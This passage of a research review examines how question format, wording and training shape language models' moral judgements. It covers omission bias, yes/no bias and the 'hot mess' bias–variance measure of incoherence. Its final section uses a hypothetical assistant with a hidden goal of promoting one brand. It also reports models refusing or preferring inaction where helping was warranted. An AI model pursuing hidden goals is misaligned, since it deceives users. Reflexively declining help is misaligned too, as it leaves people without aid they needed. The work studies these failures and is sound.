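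Their results for single attributes are more useful. For each attribute, they took about a thousand dilemmas whose options differed mainly in that attribute, and compared answers to three prompts at a time. Answers chosen by coin flip would disagree 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers disagreed 16% of the time for people against pets, 22% for more people against fewer, 45% for high against low status, 59% for young against old, and 70% for men against women. The model evidently prefers people to pets and has little preference between men and women.

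Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't do moral reasoning in these dilemmas. But having no preference between men and women is not obviously a failure, and a model with no preference that must answer has to choose on some other basis. The larger model's results on an easier version of the task support this interpretation. When the choice was between killing pedestrians and sparing them, Llama 3.1 70B was right 99.4% of the time with "Case" labels and 94.1% with letters. LLaMa2-7B was right only 51.3% of the time with letters, so we can learn almost nothing about its values from its answers to the dilemmas that used letters.

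Even the larger model changed its answers about people and pets 54% of the time when the label "Case 2" came before "Case 1", though swapping the two options changed them only 4% of the time. A preference this firm is unlikely to depend on the order of the labels, so the layout probably confused the model.

The results are similar for everyday conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the posts by blaming the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or by declining to decide. The researchers then had another model rewrite the posts, and also changed the instructions.

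| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Small irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Irrelevant details made no more difference than asking the same question again. The last three rows are not quite comparable with the others, because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four verdicts and more borderline cases. The 55% is also probably too high, because models given no instructions answered with free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people sorting such advice agreed only 66% of the time.

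Verdicts changed more often in cases where a model had already given different verdicts between runs. In the analysis that kept the two measurements separate, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. We would expect this if many of the verdicts were close calls. But the changes also tended to favor the narrator. Among the verdicts on the narrator's blame that the instructions reversed, 1,715 changed to clear the narrator and 395 changed to blame the narrator. Random variation in a sample with roughly equal numbers of verdicts on each side would produce a more even split.

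One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-defence slightly increased the blame on the narrator. The models may have learned to distrust people who defend themselves. But the remark is also some evidence about the man's attitude, so a careful judge might respond to it too.

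Question format can matter as much as culture in opinion surveys. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. In a second experiment, the models compared job application letters rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The table gives the smallest and largest effects across six contrasts.

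| Change to the question | Range of effect sizes |
|---|---|
| Four, five or six points on the rating scale | 0.031–0.088 |
| Rating letters together or separately | 0.025–0.168 |
| Playing a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064–0.367 |
| Explaining the reasons before rating | 0.015–0.770 |

The rows use different formulas, so only large differences between them mean much. I would also treat the roles separately, since a career coach and a hiring manager can reasonably look for different things in a letter.

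In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves within one school of ethics. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts that appealed to duty, three that appealed to consequences and three that appealed to character. They translated the replies of three small and medium-sized models into formal logic and looked for conflicts between replies to prompts of the same kind. The headline figure of 78% comes from the duty prompts for one scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

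Even the 18% is hard to interpret. One of the duty prompts is about whether it is right to lie to the mother, and another is about whether it is right to tell her the truth, so different answers need not conflict. Most people would also find the two replies in one supposed conflict compatible. According to the first, the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and according to the second, it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

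### Choosing, pricing and stating a principle

A forum experiment in which four models chose between gambles and also priced them found a more regular conflict. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs but prices it above the riskier one in only 35%, counting ties as half. A randomly drawn choice and pair of prices will disagree with probability 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59. Some of this is noise, since two coin flips disagree half the time. But however the choices are matched with the prices, at least 45% of the matches will disagree, which is the difference between the two rates.

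At the lowest reasoning settings, the disagreement was 48.4%, and at least 34.2 points of it couldn't have come from the matching. At the highest settings, the disagreement was 30.7%, and at least 27.1 points couldn't have come from the matching. Reasoning therefore reduced the noise more than it reduced the underlying conflict. Most of the disagreement ran in the same direction as it does in people. The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are in dollars. A model may have learned the same habit, or it may be reproducing the results of a famous experiment. Testing it on gambles with an unfamiliar structure would help distinguish the two.

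A gap can also open between a principle and its application. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then posed specific cases. If s is the share of general answers that favor a principle and r is the share of specific choices that follow it, the simplest measure of the gap is |r − s|. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the general answers predict the specific ones:

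D = r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 60% of the time, the simple gap is 0.30 and D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The simple gap averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Those averages include some comparisons between answers to different questions. One general prompt asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The matching case tells the model that it is Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asks which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself. Another pair asks whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, then has the model pick a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to both setups and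 says that choosing a pronoun in such a sentence is a reasonable forced choice, not gender bias.

### Letting the model decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed preferences more systematically. It asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. It measured the correlation between the value rankings from the two tasks.

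When models had to choose an option in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. Letting models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and dropping those answers from the ranking, raised the correlation for most models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

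The first change suggests that forced answers mix firm preferences with guesses, and that the firm preferences predict behavior better. The second can be explained by many models declining so often that few choices remained. A model that declined in 95% of the dilemmas would leave only 150 choices for ranking 16 values, so a low correlation would reflect the lack of data more than a conflict between principles and actions.

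The same researchers put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the model had a ranking and merely failed to recall it, this should have made its choices more consistent with that ranking. It did for a few models, but many became less consistent, including those in the Claude family.

The option to decline also changes the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and found unequal values, as Mazeika and colleagues had. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. This makes it hard to argue that the model firmly favors some nationalities, but it doesn't show that the model values them equally. Post-training may have taught it to call all lives equal whenever it's obvious what is being asked. Varying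 the number of lives on each side would help test this. A model that values each life equally should prefer saving a hundred people in one country to saving ten in another, but one that has only learned to avoid ranking nationalities might still answer "no preference".

### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of formats so far. It covers 5,144 situations and 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. In separate conversations, a model rated each possible response to a situation, chose between responses presented in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It also filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about values.

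Ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, and ten of the configurations passed every statistical check. Pairs with equal ratings counted as half a match, so a model that rated both responses the same in 40% of pairs could score at most 80%. The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations where the researchers could test this, but usually only slightly. The median lean was about two percentage points and the largest was about 16.

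To compare ratings and choices with free text, the study used software to score each answer on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then correlated the resulting profiles.

| Formats compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The correlations drop down the table partly because of how the values were measured. Ratings and choices concern the same written responses, which should make their profiles more alike, while the questionnaire describes people and is unrelated to the 5,144 situations. The main scoring software also found no value in almost half of the free answers, and other scorers often disagreed with it about which value came first. For these reasons, Chetvergov and colleagues treat the free-text correlations as provisional.

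One example doesn't depend on the software. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but when it chose between pairs of responses, a different response won all eight comparisons it appeared in. No single ranking of the responses gives both results. Models also strongly preferred their own free answer to the written alternatives. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median preference was 0.79 among the 17 configurations that qualified. This preference is stable, but it could be for a familiar style of writing rather than for any value in the answer.

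The values a model expresses in free text can also depend on how much it is asked to write. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked small models from five families to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with their most important values. The order of the arguments correlated only weakly with the values implied by the models' short answers, and lists of five arguments agreed poorly with longer lists.

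### Telling an artefact from a weak preference or a rule

A format effect can have at least three explanations, and all three can apply within the same study. It may be a measurement artefact, where the model fails to carry out the task or the researchers' method creates the difference. The model may have no preference, or only a weak one, so small cues determine its answer. Or it may have learned a rule that gives the cue weight even when the model has a clear reason to choose otherwise.

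| Test | Artefact | Weak or absent preference | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an easy question in the same format | Errors remain | Correct answer | Correct, unless the cue favors the wrong answer |
| Make one option much better | Effect remains | Effect soon disappears | Effect lasts until the improvement outweighs the cue |
| Put the same cue in a new subject | Depends on the layout, not the subject | Matters only in close calls | Same direction wherever the cue has its meaning |

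Increasing the stakes is probably the most useful way to tell a tie from an artefact. The direction of an effect isn't enough, because a model can break every tie the same way. GPT-4o tended to pick option A when choosing between a car and money, but stopped when the sum rose, which suggests a tie. LLaMa2-7B kept answering "(B)" even when the other answer would have saved lives, which suggests an artefact.

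Nobody seems to have run this test on the gambles, where a learned rule is most plausible. Researchers could raise the safer gamble's prize in small steps and record both the model's choices and its prices. If the model's preference is merely weak, its choices and prices should agree as soon as the safer gamble is clearly better. If choosing and pricing follow different rules, the model should firmly choose one gamble and firmly price the other higher over a wide range of prizes. This test would not show whether the conflict would survive if the model had something to gain from consistency.

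### Why averaging over formats doesn't settle it

Someone who thinks the model has a coherent goal could reply that each question format adds its own bias, and that averaging over many formats will cancel these biases and reveal the model's underlying ranking. This is true for some biases, such as a tendency to pick the first option, so researchers should always average over both orders.

Averaging the answers across both orders and different labels doesn't remove the cycle among the rescue plans, because the rule about saving more than two additional people gives the same answers, and so the same cycle, in every version.

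With the gambles, averaging across the two formats hides the conflict between them. A model that chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time has an average of 57.5%, which looks like a mild preference for safety that neither format shows. Suppose the model prices the riskier gamble at $8 and the safer one at $5, and would buy or sell at those prices. A trader could sell the model the riskier gamble for $8, offer the safer one in exchange, which the model would accept because it prefers the safer one when choosing, and then buy the safer one back for $5. The model would lose $3 each time, whatever its average preference.

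The average also depends on which formats the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. Adding three more pricing questions to the gamble questions would shift the average from a mild preference for safety to a preference for risk. An average over a fixed mix of formats can still predict how a model will behave on that mix, but most users meet only one format at a time. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore keep a separate profile for each format, and claim that two formats are linked only when answers in one predict answers in the other for the same situations.

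## Comparing a model's moral errors with human ones

A model could have learned a rule of thumb from human writing or from its training as an assistant, and comparing its errors with people's can help show which. A bias that matches people's in direction, strength and the dilemmas it affects suggests the model learned it from human writing, while a bias that people lack suggests it came from some other part of the model's training.

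A bias that a model shares with people is harder to interpret, because both may be following a principle. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Psychologists often call this a mistake, but many people believe on reflection that killing is worse than letting die. A model with a coherent goal of never causing harm would often make the same choices as people without copying them. Cases where acting would harm nobody should distinguish this model from one that copies people, because the principle gives no reason to do nothing in those cases.

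### Omission bias and saying "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. They asked the models either to advise someone facing each dilemma or to answer as a person would. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, for example over saving water in a drought. In the other 13, weighing good and bad consequences conflicted with following a moral rule, as in a case about medically assisted suicide.

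The models chose the good of the group more often than people did, and in the dilemmas about moral rules they also chose inaction more often. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so a principle against breaking such rules can't fully explain the preference.

Two studies found the omission bias again, one with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, the other with 491 people and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Both also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice.

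404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Distinguishing this tendency to say "no" from omission bias takes two more questions, in which the person is already with the roommate and helping means staying there. The percentages in this table are hypothetical.

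| Starting point | Question | Answer that means helping | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | 30% |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | 50% |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | 90% |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | 70% |

This model helps 80% of the time on average when helping means staying put and 40% when it means leaving, an omission bias of 40 percentage points. It helps 70% of the time when helping means answering "no" and 50% when it means answering "yes", a 20-point bias towards "no". A researcher who asked only the two questions about leaving would see a gap of 60 points, because the biases add together. The gap would be only 20 points for the two questions about staying, because the biases partly cancel.

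In the questions based on the forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

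People showed no omission bias in those questions. Dolan reports the same about the everyday conflicts. So the models have a stronger form of a human bias in the dilemmas about moral rules, but they also have that bias in situations where people don't. Imitation could explain the first finding but doesn't easily explain the second.

The tendency to answer "no" is a clearer mismatch between models and people, who tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreeing. In English, replacing the answers A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. But an earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was an exception.

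### The word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers "no" may be avoiding the word "yes", avoiding whichever answer comes first, or declining to endorse what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas, nearly all from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

Huang asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action. With reasoning off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the option with the better balance of costs and benefits 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". With "no" listed first, the gap works out to 49 points. The effect of the answer word is the average of the two gaps, 70 points, and the effect of its position is half the difference between them, 21 points.

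Huang also replaced the two words with letters, so that A might stand for "yes" and B for "no". If Sonnet 4.5 were reluctant to take sides, it should have picked the letter for "no" in both questions. It showed no clear preference for either answer, so it had apparently been avoiding the word "yes" rather than trying not to take sides.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. At its lowest reasoning setting, it answered the yes/no questions almost consistently, but with letters it leaned 42 points towards the affirmative, so it often both approved and opposed the same action. When Huang rewrote the whole question as Cheung and colleagues had done, the lean shrank to between 7 and 13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The lean seems to depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose".

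Of the models on the list, Claude Sonnet 5 had the strongest bias towards the word "yes", and Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from the same company, had the strongest bias towards "no". Both models learned from human writing, so a general human habit is unlikely to have caused these opposite biases. Local rules that depend on each model's training are a better explanation.

These rules may have little to do with moral values. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to one option. These positions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly steady views about these dilemmas, but the yes/no format distorted their answers. Reasoning reduced the distortion in some models, such as Sonnet 4.5, where it fell by 70 points, but did not reliably remove it.

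The size of a bias also depends on how close the decision is. Huang models the chance of choosing the cost–benefit option as:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

θ is the chooser's own position, from −1 to 1. The pull of the wording is m, which counts as positive under one wording and negative under the other, and s measures how gradually choices change as θ changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.4. At θ = 0, the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. At θ = 0.8, they give 95% and 73%, a gap of 22 points. People who found a dilemma easier than a model did would therefore seem less biased, even if the wording pulled on them just as hard.

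### Omission bias in contested dilemmas

To find hard cases for *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of these philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes.

In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to end its suffering. In one version, the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second.

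Across eight models, the average rate of double "no" answers was about 30%, compared with about 12% in a sample of the dilemmas that the researchers had not selected. This fits Huang's finding that biases are largest in close decisions. Larger models answered "no" twice less often than smaller ones from the same family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
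| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

Lee and colleagues interpret a double "no" as omission bias, but both questions are about acting, just as both questions in the roommate example are about leaving. A model that tended to answer "no" to any question would get the same score. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two biases. A model with a low score can also be inconsistent in a different way. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" twice in only 6.3% of the dilemmas but "yes" twice in 22.7%.

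Asking the models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate of double "no" answers, while asking them for a tentative answer and then an argument against it raised the rate. If the models preferred inaction on principle, stating the principle first should have preserved that preference. The preference looks more like a habit that shows up when a model answers before weighing the case. But no people answered these dilemmas, so it isn't clear whether the larger models are approaching the human level of omission bias or falling below it.

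### Tracing a bias to a stage of training

If a model gets its biases by imitating people, its base model should already have them. Cheung and colleagues tested this with three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The base model showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

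Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training probably caused both biases. Maier suggests that they were an unintended effect of companies and users rewarding answers they considered good behavior. The base model's result is ambiguous, since a model that chose almost at random would show no bias either. Centaur is a better comparison because its training was meant to make it choose as people do, and it shows that fine-tuning in general doesn't cause the biases. But the experiment covers only one family of models, and it doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

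Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also can't show whether the same fine-tuning would affect a different base model in the same way. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

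An OLMo model fine-tuned on Flan should resemble a T5 model fine-tuned on Flan if the fine-tuning data determines its biases, and an OLMo model fine-tuned on Tulu-2 if pre-training does. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one that invited the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and compared the distances between models.

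| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The separation score is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. Pre-training clearly explains more than the fine-tuning data does, but even its score of 0.104 is a weak separation. Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training is the main source of the biases is reasonable as a comparison of the two influences, but it doesn't mean that pre-training explains most of the variation.

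Their most useful result for interpreting Cheung and colleagues' work is about the tendency to judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, the base models had almost no bias of this kind, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the models' scores kept the same sign. Fine-tuning revealed the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. A chatbot bias that is absent from the base model could therefore still depend on what the base model learned.

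The two studies agree that a bias can be nearly invisible before fine-tuning and strong afterwards, but they differ on how much the choice of fine-tuning data matters. Centaur and the Llama chatbot had the same pre-training, so pre-training alone can't explain why only the chatbot had the omission and yes–no biases.

Both findings may be right. Tulu-2 and Flan are both meant to teach a model to follow instructions, whereas training a chatbot and training on a record of human choices in experiments have very different aims. Reinforcement learning may also produce the moral biases, and Itzhak and colleagues didn't use it. They trained only a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network, which could make fine-tuning look less important. The biases of their retrained models correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. But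 fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same grouping by base model, so the limited training probably isn't the whole explanation.

A better test would give each of two base models the other's full chatbot training and measure omission bias and the tendency to say "no" after each stage. If both base models developed these biases only after training on human ratings of their answers, the ratings would be the likely source.

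### Irrelevant stories

Some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question whether these experiments are sound. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in models by adding irrelevant short stories to moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, an unpleasant one a foul smell, and a neutral one getting ready for work.

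In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no story. But compared with neutral stories, the largest drop for any model was about 9 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having any story in the prompt, rather than from its unpleasantness, and may just reflect a small model's difficulty in ignoring irrelevant text.

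Judgements of other people gave stronger evidence. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma 3 4B's likelihood of calling an everyday action wrong by 53 points compared with neutral stories. The effects were less predictable when the models judged longer posts about real conflicts. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, consistently shifted less than the small ones.

These effects often go in the same direction as those in the human experiments, but the match is loose because nobody gave people the same stories and questions, and reading about a smell is different from smelling it. Qwen 3 4B's reasoning gives a more specific clue about where the bias comes from. In one case, it speculated that the user might be in a bad mood because of an earlier experience with a messy roommate, and considered how this might influence the user's decision. It was predicting what a person would do, when the question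 was what the person should do. If this is common, the bias comes from imitating human behavior more than human moral judgement.

### Human patterns in choices about money

Choices about money provide a useful comparison because the human biases are well documented. People often give small probabilities too much weight, feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. A common formula for the weight that someone gives to a probability p is:

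w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning made several families of models satisfy the axioms of expected utility more often. They also analyzed Qwen 3 4B's choices in detail. With reasoning on, it weighted probabilities nearly at their stated values, showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains, and mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff.

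Other patterns were less rational and also differed from human ones. People usually value something more once they own it, but the reasoning models valued it less. The models also almost always preferred a gamble with known odds of 50% to one with unknown odds. People share that preference, but less uniformly. A model that copied ordinary human choices should have shown all of these biases at roughly human strength. The choices with stated odds could reflect either a coherent goal of making money or a rule, learned from textbooks, of calculating the average payoff whenever a question supplies the numbers.

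Model biases can also vary by subject. GPT-4o, for example, discounted delayed money much as people do. We therefore can't tell from a single match or mismatch with human biases whether a model imitates people in general.

The researchers also prompted models to feel particular emotions. Fear made the models less willing to gamble, as it does people, but a prompt describing only mild fear stopped them from gambling entirely. Their reasoning was typically a calm discussion of the emotion, which suggests that they were portraying a frightened person and exaggerating the effect of fear. A model's bias may therefore come from imitating people even when it is stronger than the human one.

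### Levers and footbridges

In the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person and saving five. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge. People are more willing to pull the lever than to push someone, which psychologists describe as an effect of impersonal and personal framing. *A moral Turing test* found the same effect in two versions of GPT-3.5 and in a group of 30 people.

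Later models also endorse pulling the lever more often than pushing the person. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never to pushing the person. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%. The gap was 59 percentage points for o1-mini and 42 for GPT-4o.

The higher numbers may mean that o1-mini gave more weight to saving the most lives. A weaker omission bias or a weaker tendency to say "no" would also raise both numbers, because saving the five in both dilemmas required answering "yes" and taking action. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking whether to leave the lever alone and by adding a version where the trolley will hit the one person unless someone intervenes.

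A general preference for "no" or for inaction would affect the lever and footbridge dilemmas equally, so it does not easily explain why a model answers them differently. The difference resembles a human moral response. But these dilemmas are famous, so new ones with the same structure would better test whether a model responds to personal force as people do.

### Whose judgements serve as the baseline

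Comparing a model's errors with "human" errors always means comparing them with the errors of particular people. Cheung and colleagues' first sample represented the US population. The writers of a model's training text, the workers who rate its answers and the staff who write its instructions might each differ from that sample. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, about whether models stereotype the moral values of other cultures, notes that most training text comes from Western societies. A model that doesn't match Americans may still match some other group, or the idealized answers that raters prefer.

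The comparison also depends on which questions are asked. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models came closer to the general population's judgements about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that larger models' judgements of moral vignettes were further from Americans'. Larger networks are usually better at predicting text, so if they imitated the average person, both gaps should shrink. A larger model may instead portray its assistant character more consistently, and that character could agree with the public about sacrifice but disagree about other moral questions.

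Averages also make it hard to compare the sizes of biases. Suppose one person in five always favors leaving things as they are, and everyone else ignores the difference between acting and not acting. The average omission bias would be 20 points. A model that perfectly imitated one of the biased people would have a bias of 100 points and would appear to amplify a human bias fivefold. Researchers should therefore compare a model with the whole range of individuals. A bias above the average but within that range could come from imitating one kind of person. The tendency to say "no" would be stronger evidence against imitation if no sizable group of people had it.

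Refusals also make it harder to compare models with people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies. The models occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to choose anyway. The answers the models gave after being pressed may not measure the same thing as people's first answers.

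Even a close match doesn't show that the shared response is an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people often use biases and rules of thumb successfully, and a model could learn the same shortcuts without copying people. The match would be better evidence of imitation if the shortcut worked for people but was useless to the model.

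The best evidence would come from comparing human and model biases on each dilemma. If the model's biases come from imitating people, the wordings that sway people most should also sway the model most. Researchers would need to account for how evenly balanced each dilemma is, because wording could sway both people and models on difficult dilemmas even without imitation.

Comparing human and model biases would also require many dilemmas. If the correlation between them across 13 dilemmas were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82, which is compatible with no relationship. With Lee and colleagues' 218 dilemmas, it would run from about 0.39 to 0.59. Giving those dilemmas to people, with the extra questions needed to separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no", would be a much better test of whether models imitate human biases than the averages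 now available.

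## Consistent errors and scattered errors

Researchers can learn from a model's errors even without comparing them to human errors. Suppose a shopping assistant has the hidden goal of selling one company's headphones. If researchers ask it thirty times which pair is best for a runner, it should recommend that company's pair nearly every time, even when a rival's is clearly better. An assistant that is merely bad at judging headphones might recommend a different poor pair each time.

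Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, so advanced AI may fail by acting incoherently, as a "hot mess", rather than by pursuing one wrong goal. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single goal explained their behavior. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings were only impressions, so Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure coherence in language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

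### Bias and variance

Their method splits a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from their own average. For a question with four options, write the right answer as y = (1, 0, 0, 0). Write each of the model's answers, f, in the same way, so that picking the second option is (0, 1, 0, 0). If f̄ is the average answer and E averages over attempts, then:

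E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The left side is the error. For one attempt, it is the sum of the squares of the four differences between the two lists. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Its average answer is that same wrong answer, so the error is all bias. A model that picks each of the four options equally often has an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. The table adds two more models, with A as the right answer.

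| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 33% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 100% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |

The model that answers A or B gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, yet it has the highest error-incoherence, because the variance includes the difference between its right and wrong answers. The model that is never right and spreads its answers over every wrong option scores only 0.33. So a model can score high because it often gets the question right, even if its mistakes are all the same.

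### What the 2025 models did

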